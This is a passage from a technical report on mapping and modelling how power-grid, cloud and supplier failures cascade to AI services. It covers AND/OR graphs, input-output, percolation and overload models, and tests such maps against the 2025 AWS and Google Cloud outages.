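Shreedhar and colleagues used the map to compare two ways a building can lose power. In the first, the building loses its own substations. In the second, failures elsewhere split the grid into "islands", separate parts that must each match their own supply and demand. An island that can't do this loses power, even if all its substations are undamaged.

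The researchers simulated the loss of the 5% of substations most central to the main grid. This directly cut power to only 0.1% of exchange presences (each exchange is counted once for every building it uses), but the loss rose to between 8.8% and 51.7% after the grid split into 646 islands.

The range is so wide because nobody can say in general which islands would survive. When Italy separated from the European grid in 2003, and Spain and Portugal in 2025, the separated regions lost power. When the grid split into three in 2006, all three parts stayed on. The researchers therefore used two rules. Under the pessimistic rule, only the largest island survives. Under the other, an island survives if its controllable power stations have enough capacity, *G*, to cover a chosen share β of its demand *L*:

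*G* ≥ β*L*.

The pessimistic rule gives the 51.7%. The other rule gives 14.6% if an island has to meet all its demand, and 8.8% if it can keep running by meeting half. Neither rule explains all the past cases. Italy's power stations have more than enough capacity today to meet the country's demand, but when its grid separated in 2003, they were generating only about three-quarters of what the country was using.

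These percentages are not forecasts, because the simulation removes hundreds of substations at once, while the splits of 2003 and 2006 began with the loss of one or two power lines. The simulation also ignores how electricity flows through the lines that remain. For mapmakers, it mainly shows that a building's nearest substations are a poor measure of its exposure, because a failure can reach the building through the wider grid without damaging anything nearby.

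### Backup fuel and the Iberian blackout

A widely used data-centre standard from the Uptime Institute requires enough generator fuel for 12 hours. The blackout of 28 April 2025 lasted 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A Spanish data centre with the minimum fuel and no deliveries would have gone offline four hours before the grid returned.

The blackout was a useful test of the method because researchers knew what had happened. If every building has 12 hours of fuel, the calculation predicts that all 13 exchanges that operate only in Spain would go offline. But eight data-centre operators kept their Iberian sites running. They may have had more fuel than the standard minimum, or power may have returned to their areas early. One very large cloud operator reports storing up to 48 hours of fuel. In the simulation with the pessimistic rule, giving a quarter of the buildings 48 hours of fuel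 reduces the loss in a 16-hour blackout from 51.7% to 38.6%.

Even with those data centres running, traffic at four major Iberian exchanges fell by 33% to 70%. Shreedhar and colleagues suggest that many users and networks had lost power. An AI service could likewise have working chips but few people able to send requests. Estimates of damage to data centres based on the drop in traffic would then be badly wrong.

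The researchers also tested where traffic goes when a site disappears. They stopped announcing an address from one of 32 test sites around the world at a time and tracked how 404,957 addresses in other networks reached the remaining sites. In a typical test, about two-thirds of the lost site's traffic moved to the four nearest sites. For sites in continental Europe, most of the traffic that moved to these neighbours stayed on the same connected power grid, so a large blackout could take down both a site and its replacements. When the researchers shut down neighbouring sites one after another, delays stayed low until the last nearby site was gone, then rose sharply.

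### Applying the method to AI data centres

Researchers could probably also map which substations supply AI data centres, but they would need to test the three-nearest rule again. Most exchange buildings are close to substations of 110 to 220 kilovolts. A large AI campus can use far more electricity, so it may connect at a higher voltage, have its own substation or generate some of its power on site. A dedicated substation next to the campus would be easier to identify as its supply, unless it is too new to be on OpenStreetMap. A campus that draws as much power as a city can also disturb the grid by disconnecting suddenly, an effect the simulation leaves out.

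Fuel also needs to be estimated separately for inference and training. An operator may give inference chips full backup power but let training chips stop, because a training run can resume from a saved copy. Assuming 12 hours of fuel for the whole building would then be wrong for both.

Failover also works differently for AI services. Internet routing moves traffic to another site automatically, and in the researchers' experiment the remaining sites only had to receive replies to small test messages. An AI request needs a site with the right model and an available chip, so a route to a working data centre doesn't show that the service would survive.

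The biggest gap in the public data is which buildings each AI service runs in. Exchanges publish which buildings they use, but AI companies generally don't. A researcher might therefore estimate that a blackout would affect three of a country's ten AI data centres without knowing whether any hospital would lose its note tool. Information linking services to data centres has to come from the suppliers. Public data can then be used to trace what those data centres depend on, although the combined map would also be more useful to an attacker.

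Suppose North and South confirm in confidence that they use data centres A and B. The hospital finds the three substations nearest to each, and the two sets don't overlap. If each set has a 95% chance of containing the true supplier, there is at least a 90% chance that both do (100% − 5% − 5%), and therefore that A and B have different main substations. If the sets did overlap, the hospital should ask the operators whether the two buildings share a supply. Either way, A and B could still lose power together if they are in the same part of the grid when it splits.

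## Calculating how far a failure spreads

A dependency map shows which services are connected, but not how many users would lose service after a failure. Working that out takes a rule for how failures pass along the connections. Engineers, economists and physicists have developed different rules, and four kinds are in common use:

| Method | What it calculates | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AND/OR graph | Which named services stop | What each service needs, and its alternatives |
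| Inoperability model | The share of each industry's output that is lost | How much each industry relies on the others |
| Percolation | How much damage makes a pair of networks fall apart | The typical number of links per node |
| Overload model | Which sites fail as work moves between them | The load and capacity of each site |

A hospital or bank will mostly need AND/OR graphs and overload models. Inoperability models and percolation deal with whole industries or whole networks, so they may help a supervisor, but a customer can't use them to work out whether its own tool would stop.

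### AND/OR graphs

In an AND/OR graph, each service has a rule listing what it needs to work. AND joins things the service needs at the same time, and OR joins alternatives. For example, a scribe might need a sign-in system AND (North's model OR South's model). To calculate how far a failure spreads, an analyst marks the failed item as down, checks every rule, marks as down any service whose rule no longer holds, and repeats the check until no more services go down.

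The repetition matters because a failure can come back to where it started by another route. Banerjee, Das and Sen (2017), in *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks*, give an example with four parts of a power network (P1 to P4) and three parts of a communication network (C1 to C3):

| Part | Works if these work |
|---|---|
| P1 | C1 or C2 |
| P2 | C2, or both C1 and C3 |
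| P3 | C1, C2 and C3 |
| P4 | C1, C2 or C3 |
| C1 | P1, or both P2 and P3 |
| C2 | P1 or P3 |
| C3 | P1 and P2 |

Suppose P1 fails. C3 stops, because it needs both P1 and P2. P3 then stops, because it needs C3. C1 and C2 each need either P1 or P3, so they stop too, which stops P2 and P4. A single failure has stopped all seven parts in four steps. If C3 had needed only one of P1 and P2, only P1 would have failed.

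Mistaking an AND for an OR can therefore change the whole answer. A call trace doesn't distinguish them, because it records that one program called another but not whether the caller can work without a reply. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ride-hailing company dealt with this problem. Uber runs about 6,000 microservices, and about half of their requests go from a more important service to a less important one. Many of those calls should have been optional, but engineers found 4,155 cases in which the failure of a less important service could make a more important one fail. They found 3,041 by looking in live traffic for callers that consistently returned errors when a service they had called failed. They found the other 1,114 by analysing the source code, including some in code that rarely runs.

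The method treats every service as either working or not, so it doesn't account for slow service or partial capacity. The most common error is probably leaving out a requirement, which makes the predicted failure too small, while treating an optional link as essential makes the prediction too large.

Loops can also prevent a restart. If a sign-in system and a database each need the other, neither can start after a complete shutdown. A calculation that starts from a working system won't show this, because both rules hold while both are running. An analyst can find such loops by running the calculation again with everything off, then switching on only services whose rules already hold.

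The same rules can give a probability of failure. The hospital's note tool works if either North or South works. As far as the hospital knows, North needs only data centre A and South needs only data centre B, so

tool = A OR B.

If each building is down 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time. That is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year. But South's sign-in system runs in A, so South needs both buildings, and the correct rule is

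tool = A OR (A AND B) = A.

Whether the tool works depends only on A, so it is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. That is a hundred times what the hospital expected. South is still useful as a backup if North fails for another reason, such as a faulty model update. South's own customers also have more downtime than they think, because they lose service when either building is down, which happens 1.99% of the time.

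These figures don't account for capacity, and they hold only if the buildings fail independently. If one storm could cut power to both, even the 0.01% for two properly separate suppliers would be too low.

### The inoperability input-output model

A supervisor who wants to know what an AI outage would do to an economy can't write a rule for every company. The inoperability input-output model treats each industry as a single unit instead. An industry's inoperability is the share of its normal output that it can't produce. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted the idea from the economist Wassily Leontief, who described an economy by what its industries buy from each other. The equation is

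*q* = *A*\* *q* + *c*\*.

Here *q* lists the inoperability of each industry, and *c*\* lists the part that the event causes directly. *A*\* is a table showing what share of each industry's inoperability passes to each of the others.

Suppose a failure directly removes 50% of AI services. Banking takes on 0.4 of the AI industry's inoperability, because some of its work relies on AI. The AI industry takes on 0.1 of banking's, perhaps because it has trouble collecting payments. Then

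*q*(AI) = 0.5 + 0.1 × *q*(banking)

*q*(banking) = 0.4 × *q*(AI).

Putting the second equation into the first gives *q*(AI) = 0.5/(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.52, and therefore *q*(banking) ≈ 0.21. AI services lose about 52% of their output and banking about 21%.

Most of the effect comes in the first round, when banking loses 20%. The AI industry then loses another 2 percentage points, which makes banking lose another 0.8, and so on. With more industries, the solution is *q* = (*I* − *A*\*)⁻¹*c*\*, where *I* is the identity matrix. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) notes that this holds if *A*\* is stable, which means that the losses added in successive rounds shrink towards zero.

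The equation assumes that losses are proportional. If AI services lose 10% of their output, banking loses 4%, however long the outage lasts. But a real bank might lose nothing in the first hour and a lot in the second week. Haimes and Jiang describe the linear version as a first approximation to a more general model.

The model's main advantage is that governments already collect much of the data. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I* (Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues, 2005) cites the tables of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. This advantage is smaller for AI, because national accounts generally include AI services in broader industries and measure spending, which is a poor guide to how much a customer depends on a service. A bank might pay very little for a model that checks payments for fraud and still be unable to make payments without it.

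A further difficulty is that Leontief's model traces lost orders from customers back to suppliers, while the failure in the worked case spreads from supplier to customer. A calculation based directly on the model would show how much less electricity an idle AI company buys, rather than how many banks lose their fraud checks. An analyst can use a supply-side version, known as the Ghosh model, though economists have criticised its assumptions, or can estimate the shares by asking banks.

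*Assessing the economic impacts of IT service shutdown during the York flood* applies a related method to a real computing outage in England in 2015. It sets all of the failed industry's purchases and sales to zero and recalculates the output of other industries. This method suits a complete shutdown but not a 50% loss. The study holds household and government demand fixed, on the grounds that the outage was too short to change people's spending habits.

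*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2026) tests how much such calculations depend on the analyst's choices. It applies three kinds of input-output model to three large US power cuts and measures the initial damage by households cut off, electricity not supplied, and loss of light in satellite images. The choice of measure changed the estimated loss by up to 52.8% of the mean. This could happen because the measures can rank events differently. Tropical Storm Isaias in 2020 cut off about 6.4 million households and the 2021 Texas blackouts about 4 million, but the Texas blackouts left about 11 times as much electricity unsupplied. Someone estimating the damage from an AI outage would also have to choose whether to count users, requests or revenue.

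These models usually overestimate losses because they leave out customers who switch suppliers or catch up on work later. Sprintson and Oughton cite earlier findings that losses were overestimated by up to 41%, and research suggesting that the results are best read as an upper bound. For AI, I would read them that way only if the shares in the table are realistic. If the shares reflect only what banks spend, the result could be too low.

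Oosterhaven (2017) argues in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* that the model also leaves out most of the gains from a disaster, such as the extra business that South would win from North, and is therefore unsuitable for deciding which industries to protect. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015) are more favourable in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, calling it a straightforward and potentially very relevant application of standard input-output analysis. A supervisor could reasonably use the model to roughly estimate the economic cost, but not to decide which banks need a second AI supplier.

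### Percolation in coupled networks

Percolation theory studies how a network breaks into pieces as it loses nodes. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) applied it to two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. The paper, published in final form in 2010, has shaped much of the later research on cascades.

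In this model, each node in the power network is paired with one node in the communication network, and each depends on the other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its network. Removing some power nodes stops their partners in the communication network. This splits the communication network, and the nodes cut off from its largest group fail and stop their partners in the power network. Failures pass back and forth until no more nodes fail.

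For two large random networks with the same average number of links per node, *k*, the researchers' equations reduce to

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

Here *p* is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and *P* is the share still working at the end. The expression in brackets is the chance that a node stays connected to the main group in one network. It is squared because the node and its partner must both be connected. The formula for a single network is the same but without the square.

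With four links per node, a coupled pair of networks that loses 35% of its nodes ends with 46% of its original nodes working. If it loses 40%, it ends with none. A single network that loses 40% ends with 53% working, and it doesn't collapse completely until it has lost 75%. In general, a single network avoids complete collapse only if *pk* (the fraction of nodes left after the initial loss, times the links per node) is above 1, while a coupled pair needs it to be above about 2.46.

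The collapse is also sudden. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, contrasts it with the gradual decline of an isolated network. Close to the threshold, damage can pass back and forth between the networks many times before the cascade ends. According to *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), the average number of stages near the threshold grows with the fourth root of the number of nodes, so cascades in a network 10,000 times larger have about ten times as many stages.

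Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected nodes, which help a single network survive random failures, lose this advantage in a coupled pair. Such a node may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails.

The model needs very little data, so it is useful for networks that nobody can observe in detail. However, the assumptions that keep the data requirement low don't fit engineered systems well. Banerjee and colleagues object that the model treats power stations and substations alike, pairs each node with a single partner, and counts a connected group as working even if it can't generate enough power for its members.

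Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested whether this matters. They took a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes, linked it to a simulated communication network, and removed 5% of the nodes at random. Under the percolation rules, more links between the two networks always made the system weaker. The researchers then calculated how electricity would flow through the remaining lines, and let operators use the communication network to relieve overloaded ones. The result depended on what happened when communications or power failed:

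| Assumption about the link | Effect of more links |
|---|---|
| Communication nodes have backup power and keep working | Stronger system |
| Communication nodes may fail when they lose local power | Stronger system |
| Power equipment also stops as soon as its communication node fails | Weaker system |

The percolation model includes the harm a link can do but not the purpose engineers built it for. Korkali and colleagues consider the third assumption unrealistic for a well-designed grid. In a cloud, the equivalent would be servers that stop as soon as the control plane fails, and AWS says it designs its data planes to avoid this.

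Connectivity is also a weak guide to how much service remains after a failure. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. They compared the size of each blackout with the share of power stations that the average node could no longer reach. For random failures, the correlation was only 0.21. Many failures that cut off less than 10% of these connections still caused very large blackouts, so the measure gave only a rough minimum for the damage.

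Percolation models can underestimate how far a failure spreads as well as exaggerate it. Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks*, built a more detailed model of a power grid and its communication network, and found that earlier models severely underestimated cascades. An analyst can't tell which error a model is making without modelling the system in more detail.

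Percolation theory fits AI services even less well than it fits power grids. An AI scribe needs a particular model, a working sign-in system and a free chip, whether or not it belongs to the largest connected group in the network. The theory is still a useful warning that systems which rely on each other can go from mostly working to not working at all after slightly more damage, but its thresholds shouldn't be used to set a safety margin for a cloud.

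### Overload models

An AND/OR graph treats a backup as available whenever it is running. An overload model also accounts for whether the backup has room. It gives each site a load and a capacity. When a site fails, its load moves to the surviving sites. Any site pushed over its capacity also fails, and its load moves to the sites that remain.

Suppose five sites each handle 100 requests a second. One fails, leaving sites with capacities of 120, 130, 145 and 190, and software divides the 500 requests evenly among whichever sites are still working:

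| Round | Sites working | Load on each | Capacity of the sites that fail |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 4 | 125 | 120 |
| 2 | 3 | 167 | 130 and 145 |
| 3 | 1 | 500 | 190 |

All the sites fail because the software splits the load evenly. The four survivors had a total capacity of 585, more than enough for 500 requests. If the software had divided the load in proportion to capacity, each would have run at about 85% and none would have failed.

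The result also depends on what an overloaded site does. The calculation assumes that it fails completely, but many services can reject the excess requests and keep handling the rest. If the smallest site had done this, it would have turned away 5 requests a second in the first round, and the cascade would have ended there, with 1% of requests lost instead of all of them. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the supplier's software limits incoming requests, and whether rejected users retry often enough to add substantially to the load.

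A site can also lose one function and keep another. İrsoy and Yağan (2026), in *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality*, model networks in which each node does two jobs that compete for its resources. Take a server that runs AI inference and a data service. Its inference keeps working as long as

*L*₁ + *βL*₂ ≤ *C*,

where *L*₁ is the inference load, *L*₂ is the data-service load, *C* is the inference load the server could handle on its own, and *β* is how much each unit of data-service load takes away from inference. A similar condition applies to the data service. If the data service fails on one server, its load moves to the data services on other servers, and the first server has more room for inference.

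İrsoy and Yağan compared this with an older model in which a node that fails at one job fails at both. In several of their examples, a network whose nodes could fail at only one job survived larger initial failures with some nodes still doing both. In one example, where a few nodes carried much of the load, there was no comparable gain.

They also found that a larger initial failure can sometimes leave more nodes doing one of the jobs. In the server example, the data service might be the weaker of the two. As it nears collapse, its load falls on fewer and fewer servers and can stop their inference work too. A larger initial failure may make the data service collapse sooner, before it disrupts as much inference work. The effect disappeared when the researchers set *β* to zero. Tests of a map should therefore include failures of several sizes, because the largest is not always the worst for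 every function.

The researchers' formulas closely matched simulations with a million nodes, which confirms the mathematics but does not show that real clouds behave this way. Most of the analysis assumes that surviving nodes share the displaced load evenly. The results also depend strongly on how load and spare capacity vary between nodes, which operators rarely disclose. An overload model is also easy to apply to the wrong event. İrsoy and Yağan present the October 2025 AWS outage as an overload cascade, but AWS traced its start to a faulty directory entry, and an AND/OR graph describes that kind of failure better.

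### The loss of data centre A, calculated three ways

The North and South example shows how much the choice of method can matter. If A fails at the peak, when North has 600 requests a second (half of them able to switch) and South has 400, the number of unserved requests depends on what the calculation includes:

| Calculation | North's customers with no alternative | North's customers who can switch | South's own customers | Total unserved |
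|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Links alone | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Adding South's capacity of 500 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 500 |
| Adding South's sign-in system in A | 300 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |

If the calculation uses only the links and ignores capacity, every customer who can switch appears to find a working service. But South can handle only 100 more requests a second, and 300 arrive, so 200 go unserved. The table assumes that South serves its own customers first. If it gave all requests equal priority, it would receive 700 a second with capacity for 500, and its own customers would lose about 114 requests a second. South would still serve 500 requests a second in total, as long as it rejected the excess instead of failing under the load.

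South's chips in B are undamaged, but nobody can sign in to use them. Customers who had already signed in might keep working until their tokens expired, so the loss could take some time to reach 1,000.

The first calculation predicts that the hospital's note tool will keep working. The second predicts that about a third of the tool's requests will get through, unless its contract with South gives it priority. The third predicts that doctors will be writing their notes by hand.

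Adding South's capacity raised the total by 200, and adding one missing link raised it by another 500. A more sophisticated overload model of South would not have revealed that link. An analyst with limited time should probably check the records before refining the calculation, then run it with and without any link that remains uncertain.

### Why spare AI chips are scarce

South's spare capacity is an invented figure, but measurements suggest that some real regions have little room for displaced work. *WANSpec* measured delays in answers from an Anthropic model in August 2025 and again in January 2026. For users in three AWS regions, one in Europe and two in the United States, the 95th-percentile delay was shortest when requests went to another continent. The paper attributes the slow answers to queues.

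These delays occurred in ordinary operation with a small model. A region that already has queues is poorly suited to take on another region's traffic.

Queues also become a problem before a site is full. In the simplest queue model, with one server and random arrivals and processing times, the average wait is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average processing time, where *ρ* is the share of time the server is busy. The average wait is therefore 4 times the average processing time at 80% use, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit. Large sites with many chips have shorter waits at the same level of use, but these waits also rise steeply near the limit. South starts at 80%, and the calculation above fills it to 100%, so 500 unserved requests is the best case.

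Large models can fail over to fewer regions. *WANSpec* found that AWS's Bedrock service operated in 30 regions but offered Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, in only three. Losing one of those three regions would put a heavy load on the other two.

Renting more computers after a failure may not be possible either. Bansal and colleagues say that Uber would need several hundred thousand to a million processor cores within minutes if it lost a region at a busy time, and that no large cloud provider can guarantee that many. Providers also limit how much each customer can use, and raising the limit often takes days. AI chips are harder to get than the ordinary processors Uber would need, especially when other displaced customers want them too.

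Uber used to avoid the problem by running two regions that could each handle all of its traffic. It paid for twice the capacity it normally needed, but needed the full reserve for less than 20 hours a year on average. Under its new design, less important services run on the reserve in normal times. When a region fails at a busy time, Uber stops them to make room for essential services such as matching riders with drivers. It restarts some of them within an hour on machines that normally do data analysis and other batch work, and rents cloud computers only if those run out. Uber aims to reduce its total capacity from 2 to 1.3 times its normal needs, and has already freed more than a million of about four million cores.

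The approach worked in a real failover in January 2026 that lasted about 17 hours. The batch machines were ready in about eight minutes, and the availability of core trip services stayed at 99.97%. Its success depended on the earlier work on unsafe dependencies, because stopping a less important service is safe only if no essential service needs it.

An AI company could try something similar by pausing training to free chips for inference. Uber's experience doesn't show that this would work, because its system automatically excludes services that need special hardware such as AI chips. The company would also need the model's files at the training site, software ready to serve requests there, and enough network capacity for user traffic. A customer whose supplier counts training chips as its reserve should ask how long the switch took when the supplier last tried it.

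## Testing the map against past outages and drills

A mapmaker can test a map against a past outage by using it to predict which services would fail, then comparing the prediction with what happened. The mapmaker should write down the prediction before looking at what failed, because someone who knows the outcome will tend to interpret the map in its favour. The prediction should be based on a copy of the map made before the outage and on the original fault alone, such as "this database became unreachable at midnight". It should also define failure, for example as at least 5% of a service's requests returning errors for ten minutes or more. If everyone on the team remembers the outage, a colleague from elsewhere can make the prediction.

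### Precision and recall

Suppose a map covers 200 services and predicts that 40 will fail. In the real outage 50 fail, including 30 of the 40:

| | Failed | Kept working | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted to fail | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Predicted to keep working | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is the share of predicted failures that happened, which in this example is 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of actual failures that the map predicted, 30 of 50, or 60%. A tester needs both, because a map that predicts every service will fail has 100% recall but, here, only 25% precision. The share of services the map got right is a poor substitute for these two measures. It is 85% here, but a map that predicts no failures would still score 75%.

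The 20 missed failures matter most to a hospital, whose staff have no plan for them, and to a supervisor looking for suppliers that many institutions share. The ten false alarms matter more to a small firm that pays for backups it doesn't need, or to a repair team that spends the first hour of an outage checking services that still work. An insurer loses from both, since missed failures make its premiums too low and false alarms make it turn away good customers. Every service also counts equally in both percentages, so essential functions need their own list.

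The next step is to find out why the map was wrong. Suppose 12 of the 20 missed services rely on one sign-in system that the map left out. Adding that system raises recall to 84% and precision to 81%, provided it creates no new false alarms. These scores show only that the repaired map fits the outage used to repair it, so the next test should use a different outage.

False alarms need checking too. A service may have survived because its backup worked, or because the outage ended before its users' sign-in tokens expired. In the second case the dependency is real, and deleting it would make the map worse.

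### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 is a demanding test of the map because the disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, although engineers repaired the original fault in less than three. AWS traces the outage to its Northern Virginia region, where the fault occurred in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on.

Software finds DynamoDB through a DNS record that automated programs keep up to date. One program writes plans, which list the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, each in a different availability zone, apply the plans. That night one copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had applied a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan as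 out of date, which emptied the record for DynamoDB's main address in the region. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

AWS ran three copies so that it could safely lose one, but the fault came from two of them working at the same time. A map that listed the copies as alternatives would have predicted no outage.

A map with the right link, from DynamoDB to the services that use it, would have done better on what failed than on how long it took to recover:

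| Pacific time | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Connections to DynamoDB | The address record was empty |
| 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Many attempts to start new servers | The system that manages AWS's physical machines needs DynamoDB, and could not catch up when it returned |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some load balancers, which share traffic between servers | Health checks failed on new servers whose network connections were not ready |

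The management system had to renew its record of every physical machine. There were so many machines that renewals timed out and went back into the queue, and the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried other remedies before they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system at 4:14 a.m. Later, automatic failover removed working load balancers from service because of the faulty health checks, and engineers switched failover off at 9:36 a.m. to get the capacity back. An AND/OR graph can predict most of these failures, but the mapmaker also needs recovery times and queue sizes to predict how long the outage will last.

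The main link was already public knowledge. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 failure in which problems with the same database, in the same part of the United States, spread to other services.

Customers in other regions had problems too. Besides the data-warehouse logins that failed worldwide, some types of login to AWS's management console failed outside Virginia until 1:25 a.m. In a notice that morning, quoted by Sayer, AWS said the trouble extended to global services that relied on the region, including updates to its identity system. In Britain, a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025) lists four affected public bodies: the Home Office, the tax authority HMRC, the benefits department DWP and the driver licensing agency DVLA. Gerace (2025), in *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial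 firms after Amazon server outage*, adds the lenders Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland.

Computer Weekly reports that the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury whether it was concerned that key parts of Britain's IT appeared to be hosted abroad. Hosting abroad is only one possible explanation for the disruption, because a login or a supplier's software could also have relied on Virginia. A department's engineers can find out which it was by looking for the first failed call in their logs from that morning.

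Among AI services, the search company Perplexity gives the clearest test. Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025), a copy of the company's status record, shows that Perplexity's website and API had trouble for three hours and two minutes, starting six minutes after the database fault. IsDown's *Outage in Perplexity* (2025) records a second incident that lasted about five hours and began at 8:53 a.m. Pacific time, if IsDown's times are in UTC. Perplexity linked both to AWS. The first matches the loss of DynamoDB, and the second matches the later trouble with new servers and load balancers. A map that connected Perplexity only to DynamoDB would have counted as correct for the day but missed the longer incident.

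Amazon's voice assistant also failed for many users. CyberInsider reports that some could not set alarms or control devices in their homes. Callers to companies that use Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre service, heard busy tones or silence. An AI agent answering such a line would have been unreachable even if its model was still running.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 tests whether a map should show regions as separate. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, attributes the outage to Service Control, a system that checks whether each API request has permission and is within the customer's usage limits. Service Control runs separately in every region and reads from a database there. But usage limits apply worldwide, so Google copies policy changes to all the regional databases almost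 instantly.

On 29 May Google added new code to Service Control, releasing it one region at a time. The gradual release did not expose the fault, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system and reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in all of them.

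Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. In one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

A map with no link between Google's regions would have had poor recall, since it could have predicted the failure of at most one region. To predict this outage correctly, the map needs to include the shared policy data and show that every region depends on it. A map that predicted the loss of everything at Google would have had poor precision, because the primary failure did not directly affect infrastructure that was already running, as BTW Media notes.

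The AI services that failed included Google's Vertex AI, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages*. The effects on Cloudflare were more severe. Hartman and Desai (2025) report in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* that every inference request to Workers AI, the company's service for running models, failed during an outage of two hours and 28 minutes. Error rates at AI Gateway, which passes requests to other companies' models, peaked at 97%. Workers AI gets its configuration and routing information from a Cloudflare data store called Workers KV, and part of KV's central storage was in the outside cloud. Inference requests failed because Cloudflare's software could not look up where to send them.

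A map of Cloudflare's dependencies from 2024 would have led a tester to wrongly predict that Workers AI would survive the June 2025 outage. The map would have been correct when it was made, because Workers KV then kept its data with two outside storage companies and could run on either. Robinson and Trautmann explain in *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* that Cloudflare dropped one of them earlier in 2025, knowing the risk, as a temporary step while it built its own storage. After the outage, Cloudflare considered bringing the old supplier back, but the equipment for using it was gone and the code no longer worked properly.

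Google had another common-cause failure inside its own AI service on 27 February 2026. Google Cloud reports that a configuration change disrupted a safety filter used by all Gemini models, and that customers received errors from US regions and the global endpoint for almost two hours. Keeping a second Gemini model as a backup would not have helped. A map needs to list the filter as a separate entry to predict this kind of failure.

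### Status pages, complaints and insurers' estimates

The companies' reports explain causes well but rarely give the number of users who lost service. Testers have to get that number from other sources, which each measure something different.

Reported lengths of the June outage differ. The *Incident Review* (2025) from GitLab, which hosts software code, gives two hours and 56 minutes for GitLab's own services. Google's first summary, which TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces, gives three hours. Google's status entry stayed open for seven hours and 27 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). A customer's own review is the best of these for testing that customer's map, because it describes the outage's effect on the customer rather than the supplier's repairs.

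Status pages can also be late. Google's went down in the outage, and its first notice appeared at 11:46 a.m. Pacific time, about an hour after the crashes began. Ventrata, whose online checkout relied on Google Cloud, had posted a warning to its customers 19 minutes earlier.

Counting status entries is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that reports small faults promptly will look worse than one that reports only large ones. For February 2026, IsDown (2026) lists 55 incidents at Anthropic, 23 at OpenAI and none at xAI. Anthropic's incidents total about 282 hours, but many involved higher error rates in particular models, so the total doesn't mean that Claude was down for that long. The only Gemini incident IsDown lists lasted about 86 hours, so it cannot be the two-hour failure of 27 February, which Google recorded on its cloud status page instead.

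Complaints come from users, so they can reveal trouble that a company hasn't announced. Downdetector, which collects them, belongs to the company Ookla. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes Ookla's analysis of US reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Ookla counted a high-disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. The four services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026:

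| Service | High-disruption days, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Claude | 39 |
| Gemini | 7 |
| Copilot | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 |

Claude therefore passed the threshold on 43% of the quarter's 90 days. User growth probably explains some of this. Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day in March, three times as many as in February. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole study, which began in January 2025, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily towards the end, even if its reliability per user stayed the same. ChatGPT already had a large audience, so it needed a much bigger surge in reports to pass. The figures are good evidence that disruption to AI services became more noticeable, but weaker evidence about which service was least reliable.

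The number of outage reports doesn't show how many users were affected. Ookla counted almost 96,000 US reports when Microsoft's content delivery network failed on 29 October 2025, while Actuarial Review cites a Downdetector estimate of nearly 20,000 affected users. The smaller figure may be a count from one moment and the larger one a total for the day. The AWS outage led to more than 315,000 US reports. Users also tend to report the app they are using, even when the failure is at one of its suppliers. CRN noted in June 2025 that it was unclear whether the surges in reports for other apps had anything to do with Google or Cloudflare.

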